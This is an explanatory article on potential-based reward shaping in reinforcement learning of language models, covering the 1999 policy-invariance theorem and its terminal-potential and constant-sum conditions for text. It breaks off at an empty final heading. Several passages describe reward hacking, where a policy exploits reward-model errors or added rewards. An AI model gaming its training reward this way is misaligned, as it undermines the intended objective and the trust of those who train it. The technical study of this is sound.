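# Potential-based shaping of dense rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

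## Language generation as a sequence of decisions, and where its rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task whose own reward comes late, and a 1999 theorem gives conditions under which these added rewards leave the best course of action unchanged. Since 2024, researchers have applied the technique to language models, which in most training setups receive a single score for a response of hundreds or thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). What the theorem guarantees for language models depends on how one describes text generation as a decision problem and on where the score comes from.

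### Tokens as actions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each move. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models in the usual way. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state, is the language model. The transition appends the chosen token to the prefix, so it is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from sampling tokens. An episode is one complete response, which ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The prefix at that point is a terminal state, and *From r to Q* (2024)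 defines all rewards after it as zero.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives k steps after the starting step multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The reward-to-go is the same sum starting from a given step and running to the end of the episode. Suppose the prompt is "What is 3 × 4 + 5?", the model answers "12 + 5 = 17", each number or sign is one token, and a program returns 1 for a right answer.

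| Step | State (prefix) | Action | Reward | Reward-to-go, γ = 1 | Reward-to-go, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | prompt | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | prompt, 12 | + | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | prompt, 12 + | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | prompt, 12 + 5 | = | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 4 | prompt, 12 + 5 = | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | prompt, 12 + 5 = 17 | end of response | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, a long correct answer would earn a smaller return than a short one. Yang and colleagues point out that this discounting implicitly favors brevity, and that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1. This is safe because every response has finite length.

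Many papers treat the whole response as one action, rather than each token. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), calls its set-up a "bandit environment" because the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a score, which ends the episode. *Back to Basics* (2024) defends this simplification by arguing that the transitions are deterministic. The environment adds nothing between the first token and the last, so the problem reduces to a single decision made at the prompt.

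When only the whole response is scored, the two views give the same update. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the response more likely in proportion to its score is the same as weighting every token in it by that score. But the single-action view has no intermediate states to which intermediate rewards could be assigned, so work on dense rewards (rewards at every token, reasoning step or agent turn) needs the token-level view or a coarser version of it. For agents that use tools or browse the web, the coarser version treats a whole turn as the action. Transitions are then no longer deterministic because, as Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the next state depends on what the tool or web page returns, and the agent may see only part of it.

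### The outcome reward and the KL penalty

A single score for a finished response is an outcome reward, and it usually comes from one of two places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number for a prompt and a response. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt and fitted the reward model to the resulting pairs. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

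P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of 2 points thus corresponds to a preference probability of about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over pairs in which the labeler preferred y₁. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out, adding one constant to every score does not change the loss. The constant could also differ from prompt to prompt, since labelers compare responses to the same prompt. The zero point of a reward model is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

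The scores are also only estimates. In the same project, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were not trained on about 70% of the time. Training can move a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while performance on the intended objective stalls or gets worse.

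Developers don't need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the reward model in the RLHF objective with a verification function, which returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends such rewards wherever the task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. However, a program usually can't check open-ended helpfulness, and one that checks only the final answer will also reward correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

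To limit exploitation of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting away from a reference model, in their case the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reward at step t becomes

rₜ = (outcome reward if the response ends here, otherwise 0) − β [log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | sₜ)],

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a token probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, then with β = 0.05 that token costs about 0.035. Summed over a response and averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

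The KL penalty coefficient β varies between papers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses β = 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which are harder to over-optimise. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with correctness as the only reward, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

The KL penalty is, strictly, already a reward at every token. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty gives no information about how to raise the outcome reward and acts only as a regulariser. It still changes the objective, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward balances a high score against closeness to the reference model. Anyone making a claim about "the optimal policy" of a language model therefore has to say whether the reward includes the penalty.

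### From rewards to updates

Training changes the model's parameters so that the expected return goes up. The policy gradient is the direction in which it goes up fastest, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, collect its standard forms in one expression:

g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The algorithm samples responses from the current policy, then makes each sampled token more probable in its context if the weight Ψₜ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The simplest weight is the return of the whole episode. Reward-to-go is better because it removes noise by leaving out rewards that came before the token, which the token cannot affect. The two weights are equal with an outcome reward alone and γ = 1, as the fifth column of the table shows, but differ when rewards also arrive before the end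 of the response.

A second source of noise is the level of the scores. If two responses to a prompt score 10.2 and 9.8, weighting by raw returns reinforces both almost equally. Subtracting a baseline of 10 leaves weights of 0.2 and −0.2, so the update favours the better response. A baseline does not bias the gradient if it depends on the state but not on the action. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a constant weight on all of them averages out to no change.

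The natural baseline is the return that the policy can expect from the present state, V(s). A critic is a learned estimate of that quantity. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Say the model goes on to solve a problem 60% of the time from a certain prefix, and 75% of the time once it has written a particular next token. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, that token has an advantage of 0.15. Schulman and colleagues note that the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any weight; the difficulty is that nobody knows it, and algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

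Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a critic V alongside the policy. At each token it uses the critic to compute a temporal-difference error, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Generalised advantage estimation then adds up the errors from that token onward with shrinking weights: Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … At λ = 0 only the first term counts, which keeps the variance low but lets the critic's mistakes bias the gradient. At λ = 1 the sum reduces to reward-to-go minus V(sₜ), which removes that bias but has high variance. Intermediate values balance bias against variance. In long responses, early tokens can depend on the critic for nearly all their information about the outcome, because with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 a temporal-difference error 100 tokens ahead has a weight of only 0.6%. PPO also clips its objective, which, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*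 (2017) explains, removes the incentive to move the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: a critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath runs. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has side effects that need separate treatment. If one of four responses is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become advantages of about 1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. With outcome rewards, every token in a response gets that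 response's advantage. The policy learns nothing from a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, so the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* filters such groups out. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

### One score for many decisions

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem and makes one mistake, 6 × 8 = 46, in the seventh step. The other nine steps are sound, but the final answer is wrong, so the program returns 0. If other responses in the group succeeded, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in all ten steps, with the same weight on each. Determining which decisions were responsible for a reward that arrives only at the end is called the credit-assignment problem.

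Given enough samples, a uniform penalty on every step of a failed solution can still single out the mistake. Sound steps also appear in correct solutions, where they get a positive weight, so the mistake accumulates a larger net penalty than the steps around it. But learning this way is inefficient. Schulman and colleagues describe how the variance of the gradient grows with the length of an episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. An accurate critic would identify the mistake at once. If the mistake were at step seven, and the chance of success fell from 80% before it to 10% after it, that step's advantage would be −0.7, while the advantages of the steps around it would stay near zero. However, the critic has to learn from the same scores, which arrive only at the end of a solution.

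Length makes the problem worse. According to Zhang, a reasoning response runs from about 500 tokens on grade-school problems to 30,000 or more on hard competition problems. Agent episodes are much longer, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task in one software-repair setup. In such an episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the problem for agents into two questions: how much credit for the final result each action deserves, and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. It warns that a method for the second can silently undo the answer to the first.

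Dense rewards are the obvious remedy for sparse rewards, and researchers get them in three ways. They split the outcome score among the tokens of the response, train process reward models to score intermediate reasoning steps, or measure progress on the task itself, such as the number of software tests that pass after each edit.

All three give the algorithm feedback before the response ends, but Yang and colleagues warn that every added reward component creates a new opportunity for reward hacking. For example, a scheme might keep the outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and add 0.1 for each sound step. A correct solution with five sound steps then earns 1.5, while a wrong solution with nineteen sound steps out of twenty earns 1.9, so the wrong solution ranks higher. Other added rewards would have preserved the original ranking. When does adding such rewards change what the model learns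 to do, rather than only how quickly it learns?

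## The potential-based shaping theorem and its conditions

Added rewards can change which behaviour is best. For example, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and drive it to a goal. Their reward scheme paid the agent for each bit of progress towards the goal, while riding in the opposite direction cost it nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In each circle, it collected reward while moving towards the goal and received no penalty while moving away.

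Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting, so the direct route has a total reward of 100 − 3 = 97. If each move to the right between positions gets a bonus of 3, its reward becomes 2, while a move to the left still has a reward of −1. An agent can then gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth between two neighbouring positions indefinitely. Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move to the left fixes this, because a round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus.

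### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the shaping reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has 9. Moves to the right gain 3 and moves to the left lose 3.

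The theorem states that, for any Φ, the shaped reward R + F has the same optimal policies as the original reward R, a property called policy invariance. If γ = 1, the task must also have an end state that yields no further rewards and that every policy eventually reaches, because otherwise returns could be infinite. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes on stochastic control, Porteus had already proved a similar result in operations research in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

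### Why the added rewards cancel

Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and stops. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out its shaped return:

Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗ rₜ + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with both sums running from t = 0 to N − 1.

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs. Entering s₁ adds γΦ(s₁). Leaving s₁ subtracts Φ(s₁) one step later, when the discount has shrunk it to γΦ(s₁). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the last potential is zero, the return changes by −Φ(s₀) and nothing else. Here is a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 5, 4 and finally 0:

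| Step t | Φ before | Φ after | F = 0.9 × Φ after − Φ before | γᵗF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1.4 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −4.0 | −3.24 |
| Total | | | | −2.00 |

The total is −2, the negative of the first potential. Any other route from the same start to an end with zero potential would also total −2, whatever the intermediate potentials.

The same sum holds from any state s in the middle of an episode. Fix the action a taken there, average over everything that can happen afterwards, and the result is

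Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the expected return with shaping. The subtracted number is the same for every action in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen reaches this identity for optimal policies through the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, turns the original task's equation into the shaped task's equation.

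The identity holds for every policy, not only for optimal ones, so V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore doesn't change the true advantages, and A′(s, a) = A(s, a). It also preserves the ranking of all policies. If one policy earns 3 points less than another from a given start, it still does after shaping. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is thus equally close to optimal in the original task.

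### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for a designer who must choose F without knowing the task's transitions or rewards. If F is not potential-based, then some combination of transitions and rewards exists for which optimal policies of the shaped task are suboptimal in the original. They therefore describe the potential-based form as necessary unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

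If F is not potential-based, adding it can change which route is best in some environments. To see why, suppose that from each state s, every route to the end collected the same discounted total of added rewards, G(s). Taking one step from s to s′ would then give G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′), which rearranges to F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −G, so F would be potential-based. Therefore, if F is not potential-based, some state must have two routes to the end with different totals, say 5 and 2. In an environment where the second route earns 1 point more before F is added, the second route is better without F, but the first is better by 2 points with it.

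An added reward that is not potential-based can still leave the optimal policy of a given task unchanged. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10, another earns 0, and the episode ends after either. Now add a bonus of 1 for the worse action. If both endings have zero potential, no potential function can produce this bonus, but the better action still earns 10 against 1. The bonus would reverse the ranking only if the original gap were smaller than 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of each particular task. A method outside the potential-based form therefore lacks the general guarantee, but showing that it changes the optimum requires a separate argument about the task.

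### The potential must not depend on the action

The proof works because Φ(s) is the same for all actions available in s. A potential that depends on the action can change which action is best. Suppose action A is worth 10, action B is worth 8, and both end the episode. A designer who suspects that A is better gives (s, A) a potential of 4 and (s, B) a potential of 0. Since the potential at the end is zero, the shaping rewards are −4 for A and 0 for B. A is now worth 6 and B is still worth 8, so the potential meant to favour A makes B look better.

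Advice about actions is often what a designer has, though, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, credit Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan with extending the guarantee to it. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a),

and this offset differs between actions. The agent must therefore add the advice back when it chooses, by picking the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In the example this gives 6 + 4 = 10 for A and 8 + 0 = 8 for B, which restores the correct choice. An agent that simply maximised Q′ would have no guarantee.

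The advice can also look backwards, with a reward of Φ(s, a) minus the previous pair's potential divided by γ. When these rewards are summed with discounting from any step onward, the intermediate potentials cancel. The potential of the previous state and action remains, but the current choice cannot change it, so the agent can select actions in the usual way. The last action's potential also stays in the return unless a final correction removes it.

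### The potential must be zero where the episode ends

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the telescoping sum depends on where the episode ends, so it depends on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state with zero potential, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the terminal state with zero reward. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original choice between 0 and 100.

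Ng and colleagues left shaping rewards undefined in goal states because an agent takes no action there. Grześ argues that this overlooks the source of the problem, which is that the goal's potential is part of the shaping reward for the step that reaches the goal.

An earlier proposal by Grześ, to set the shaping reward of the last step to zero, does not work either. Suppose the potentials of 1,000 and 10 are moved to the states just before the two endings. The agent receives a shaping reward of 1,000 or 10 on reaching one of these states, and keeps it if the last step has no shaping reward. If the terminal potential is zero instead, the last step's shaping reward is −1,000 or −10, which cancels the earlier gain.

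A terminal potential that is the same for every ending is also harmless when γ = 1. The goal in Klassen's example has a potential of 9, which raises the return of the direct route from 97 to 106 and that of every other route to the goal by the same 9. With discounting, a shared terminal potential is safe only if all episodes have the same length. When γ = 0.9, a terminal potential of 10 leaves a bonus of 8.1 after 2 steps but only 3.5 after 10, so it favours early endings.

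Grześ also applies the condition to episodes that stop at a step limit. Suppose γ = 1, the start state has zero potential, and finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and leads to an end state with zero potential. An agent that instead moves to an unfinished state with a potential of 5 and stays there until the limit receives a total of 5 for failing. The potential of that state must therefore count as zero in an episode that stops there, but it can remain 5 in episodes that continue past it.

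Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build the condition into their definition of the potential. Their system controls simulated robots and learns Φ from a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. They set Φ to zero in terminal states and keep it between 0 and 0.9 in all others. The ceiling of 0.9 keeps the total reward for the final step positive, because that step earns 1 for reaching the goal but loses the potential of the state before it. Had that potential been 5, the step into the goal would have brought −4. The optimal policy would not have changed, but a learner that had not yet connected this loss with its earlier gains on the same route could have been discouraged from reaching the goal.

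### The shaping reward must use the return's discount factor

Devlin and Kudenko state that the γ in the shaping reward has to be the same one that the learning algorithm uses. A tempting simplification is to reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while continuing to discount the return. Writing Φ(s′) as γΦ(s′) + (1 − γ)Φ(s′) shows what this adds:

Σ γᵗ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁).

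The first two terms are the usual remainder. The last term adds reward for every step the agent spends in a state with positive potential, so it can encourage long episodes.

For example, let γ = 0.9, let every state before the end have a potential of 20, and let the agent receive a reward of 10 at the last step for finishing the task. It can finish in 2 steps or in 20. Without shaping, the discounted returns are 9 and 1.35, so the quick solution is better. With the plain difference in potential, every shaping reward is zero except the last, which is −20. Discounted, it is −18 in the quick episode and −2.70 in the slow one, so the shaped returns are −9 and −1.35 and the slow solution is better. With γ included, the shaping reward would be −2 at each step before the last, and the discounted shaping rewards would sum to −20 in both episodes. The returns would be −11 and −18.65, so the quick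 solution would again be better.

Negative potentials instead favour short episodes. Language-model training usually sets γ = 1, which makes the extra term zero and the two formulas identical.

### A changing potential must use matching values

Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential. Many systems learn the potential during training, however, so a state's value can change between the moment the agent enters it and the moment it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward takes the form

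F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The amount subtracted on leaving a state is then the amount credited on entering it, and the sum telescopes as before. Their proof runs over an endless sequence of steps. In episodes that stop, the last potential must still be zero, and Grześ notes that his analysis covers changing potentials too.

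Shaping can change which route looks better if a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and departure. Suppose γ = 1 and the start and end both have zero potential. One route gives a reward of 10 and passes through a state m, while the other gives 8 and leads straight to the end. The agent enters m when Φ(m) = 2, an update then raises Φ(m) to 7, and the program uses the new value when the agent leaves. Shaping therefore adds 2 and subtracts 7, so the return of the route through m falls from 10 to 5, below the other route's 8. A single mismatch like this would be noise, but if training keeps raising the potential, the error always has the same sign and the learner can settle on the wrong route.

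Devlin and Kudenko tested their form of shaping on a maze whose shortest solution takes 41 steps. In one condition, they gave each square a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In the other, they drew the potential between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to push the agent away from the goal. Neither potential converged, but over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents still learned the 41-step route in both conditions, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

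When an algorithm stores past experience and learns from it again, shaping rewards computed under an old potential do not cancel against those computed under the current one. Müller and Kudenko therefore recompute all stored shaping rewards whenever they update the potential, so that each stored step uses a single version of Φ. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation among the parts of modern training systems that affect whether the guarantee holds. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how fast a potential can change without destabilising the learner.

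### Shaping as an initial guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another way to understand the theorem. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

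Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Suppose the first learner's table starts at zero, γ = 1, and both learners move from a state with potential 2 to a non-terminal state with potential 5 without any reward from the task. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 3, so its entry for the old state is 3 too low. The second receives no reward, but its table lists 5 for the new state and 2 for the old one, so its entry for the old state is also 3 too low. Both make the same correction, and by induction they keep doing so for as long as they have the same experiences. Their tables therefore continue to differ by exactly Φ(s).

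That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as nearly all standard exploration rules do. Wiewiora extends the result to other methods that update a value from the estimate at the next step, and suggests that with a finite table, one can set the initial values instead of using shaping rewards. A neural network has no table of values to set, so shaping can still be useful there.

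The equivalence explains how an arbitrary potential can be safe. The potential acts as a first guess at each state's value, which experience gradually corrects. The equivalence also indicates what makes a potential good. Klassen points out that if Φ equals V*, the expected return from each state under optimal play, then the optimal values of the shaped task are zero everywhere. The shaped reward for a step then averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any other, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. In one of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. They estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −10 for a square 8 moves away.

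Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping with a potential is not equivalent to initializing a learner's values with it if the potential changes during training, because the initial values are set before those changes occur. The optimal policy stays the same, but the shaped learner and the initialized learner can explore differently while learning it.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem does not cover learning speed. A bad potential can make learning slower than it would be with no shaping, as the maze experiment showed, so Müller and Kudenko are too generous when they argue that errors in their learned potential can only reduce the gain in efficiency and cannot make the final policy worse. Wiewiora's result explains the slowdown, because it shows that a potential acts like a choice of initial values. In tasks where an agent must find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the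 search take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while values that start too high keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. A poor potential can therefore delay the first success so long that a training run with a fixed budget ends before reaching it.

Training may arrive at a different policy even though shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. Shaping changes which actions the agent tries early on, and those actions still affect the policy when training stops after a finite number of updates. In a game with two learners, the theorem's counterpart preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the outcomes from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In Devlin and Kudenko's version, the first player can opt for a safe 5 points or enter a state where both players get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned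 to earn the 10 points less than 10% of the time. With random, constantly changing potentials they did so more often, although the equilibria were the same in all conditions. Shaping can likewise change the final policy of a single learner that has several equally good policies or gets stuck before reaching the best one.

The theorem takes the original reward as given, so shaping does not correct its errors. Suppose a reward model scores a fluent but wrong answer at 0.9 and a plain correct answer at 0.7. Both responses start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 and a zero terminal potential, shaping subtracts the same number from both returns, and the wrong answer still scores 0.2 higher.

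## What the theorem implies when every state is a text prefix

On a grid, an agent can reach the same square by several routes and return to a square it has left, which makes the potential-based form restrictive. Without discounting, the differences of potentials must add up to zero around any loop, because the agent ends where it started. They must also add up to the same number along any two routes between the same squares. In text, every token lengthens the prefix, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given prefix.

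### Every token-level reward has the potential-based form

Take any added reward f(s, a) that depends only on the prefix s and the next token a, and let γ = 1. Give the prompt a potential of 0, and give every longer prefix the potential

Φ(s followed by a) = Φ(s) + f(s, a).

When γ = 1, the potential Φ(s) of a prefix s can be defined as the sum of the added rewards f on the way to it. Only one route leads to each prefix, so this sum is unique and f equals Φ(next prefix) − Φ(s). On a grid, this definition can fail because two routes to the same square may give different sums. If γ is below 1, setting Φ(next prefix) to (Φ(s) + f)/γ makes f equal to γΦ(next prefix) − Φ(s).

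A reward of 0.01 for every comma is therefore potential-based, with Φ equal to 0.01 times the number of commas so far. The earlier reward of 0.1 for every sound reasoning step is also potential-based. Its potential ends at 1.9 for the wrong solution with nineteen sound steps and at 0.5 for the correct solution with five.

The rewards in a textual version of the bicycle's circles also count as potential-based shaping. Suppose a model writes a correct step, retracts it and writes it again, earning 0.1 each time it writes the step and losing nothing when it retracts it. If the retraction returned the model to its old state, no potential could produce these rewards. But the prefix now contains the step, the retraction and the second copy, and this longer prefix can have a higher potential.

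*From r to Q\** defines two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) for some potential Φ, and cites the 1999 theorem for the claim that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies. Read literally, this definition makes all token-level rewards equivalent, because the difference between any two can be written in this form when every state is a text prefix. The paper's main theorem adds the missing condition that the potential, here the value function, must be zero in all terminal states.

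For text, then, the potential-based form alone guarantees nothing. Whether the optimum survives depends on the terminal potential.

### The constant-sum condition

Checking the sum of the added rewards is often easier than looking for a potential. The constant-sum condition holds if, for each prompt, the added rewards sum to the same number for every complete response. With γ = 1, a potential-based reward sums to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt), so the condition requires all responses to a prompt to have the same terminal potential, most simply zero. The sum may differ between prompts because a response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt.

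With γ = 1, added rewards preserve the set of optimal policies for every outcome reward if and only if they meet this condition. To prove both directions, let R(y) be the outcome reward of a response y and B(y) the sum of its added rewards.

Suppose first that B(y) = C for every response to a prompt. The return of each response rises by C, so the expected return of every policy on that prompt also rises by C. The differences in expected return between policies don't change, so the optimal policies stay the same.

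Now suppose that the condition fails, so that B(y) is larger than B(z) for two responses y and z to the same prompt. An outcome reward can score z above y by half of B(y) − B(z), and score every other response low enough that it stays below both, with or without the added rewards. Before the addition, z is the only best response to this prompt. Afterwards y is the only best response, because B(y) exceeds B(z) by twice z's lead in outcome reward.

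For example, suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each a or b. The four responses aa, ab, ba and bb have outcome rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The potentials are 0.4 for the prompt, 0.7 after a first token a, and 0.2 after a first token b. The table compares setting every terminal potential to zero with setting them to 0.5 for aa, 0.9 for ab, and zero for ba and bb.

| Response | Outcome reward | F for first token | F for second token, all terminal potentials zero | Total | F for second token, 0.5 for aa and 0.9 for ab | Total |
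|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| ab | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| ba | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| bb | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

When the terminal potentials are zero, the total reward of every response falls by 0.4, so the ranking stays the same. With the other terminal potentials, ab ranks above aa, even though every added reward is still a difference of potentials.

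If the outcome reward can only be 0 or 1 and the added sums of any two responses differ by less than 1, every correct response still scores higher than every wrong one, so a model trained to the optimum will still answer correctly. However, it will produce only the correct responses with the largest added sum, for instance the ones with the most commas, so the added rewards shrink the set of optimal policies.

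The condition also requires the last potential to count as zero when a response hits the length limit, as in any episode that stops at a step limit. A program that sets Φ to zero only at the end-of-sequence token therefore violates the condition.

For agents, a state that contains the whole transcript also has only one history, so any per-turn reward is potential-based. A constant sum still preserves the optimum, but it is no longer necessary, because the agent does not control everything in the transcript. Only the expected sum has to be the same under every policy. For example, if a tool's reply randomly adds 1 to the total, with a probability the agent cannot affect, the sum varies between transcripts but no policy gains from it.

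### Two potentials that end at zero

*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) applies shaping to a token-by-token task and meets the condition. The system tries to recover the text prompt behind an AI-generated image. A captioning model writes a candidate prompt, and a text-to-image model turns it into a picture. The outcome reward is the similarity between this picture and the target, measured with CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in a shared space. The potential of an unfinished prompt is the CLIP similarity between its text and the target image, multiplied by a constant.

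At the last step, the model receives the outcome reward minus the current potential, so the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) for every candidate prompt. Without that subtraction, a prompt whose wording resembled the target image would keep a bonus even if the image it produced looked nothing like the target.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential based on length. They train a model to predict from any prefix how much text remains, on a scale from −1 for a very long remainder to 0 at the end. They suggest freezing the model, using its predictions as Φ and setting Φ to zero at the end-of-sequence token. With γ = 1, a token that shortens the predicted remainder earns a positive shaping reward, but these rewards sum to the same total for every response to a given prompt, so short responses gain no overall advantage. If the prediction at the prompt is −0.6,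 the total is 0.6 whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000.

A developer who wants shorter responses must therefore add a length penalty to the objective, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a separate use of the same model. They did not train a policy for either use. Their length model has its own discount factor, which sets the scale of its predictions. That factor doesn't have to match the γ of the return, because any function of the prefix can serve as a potential.

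### The optimum under a KL penalty

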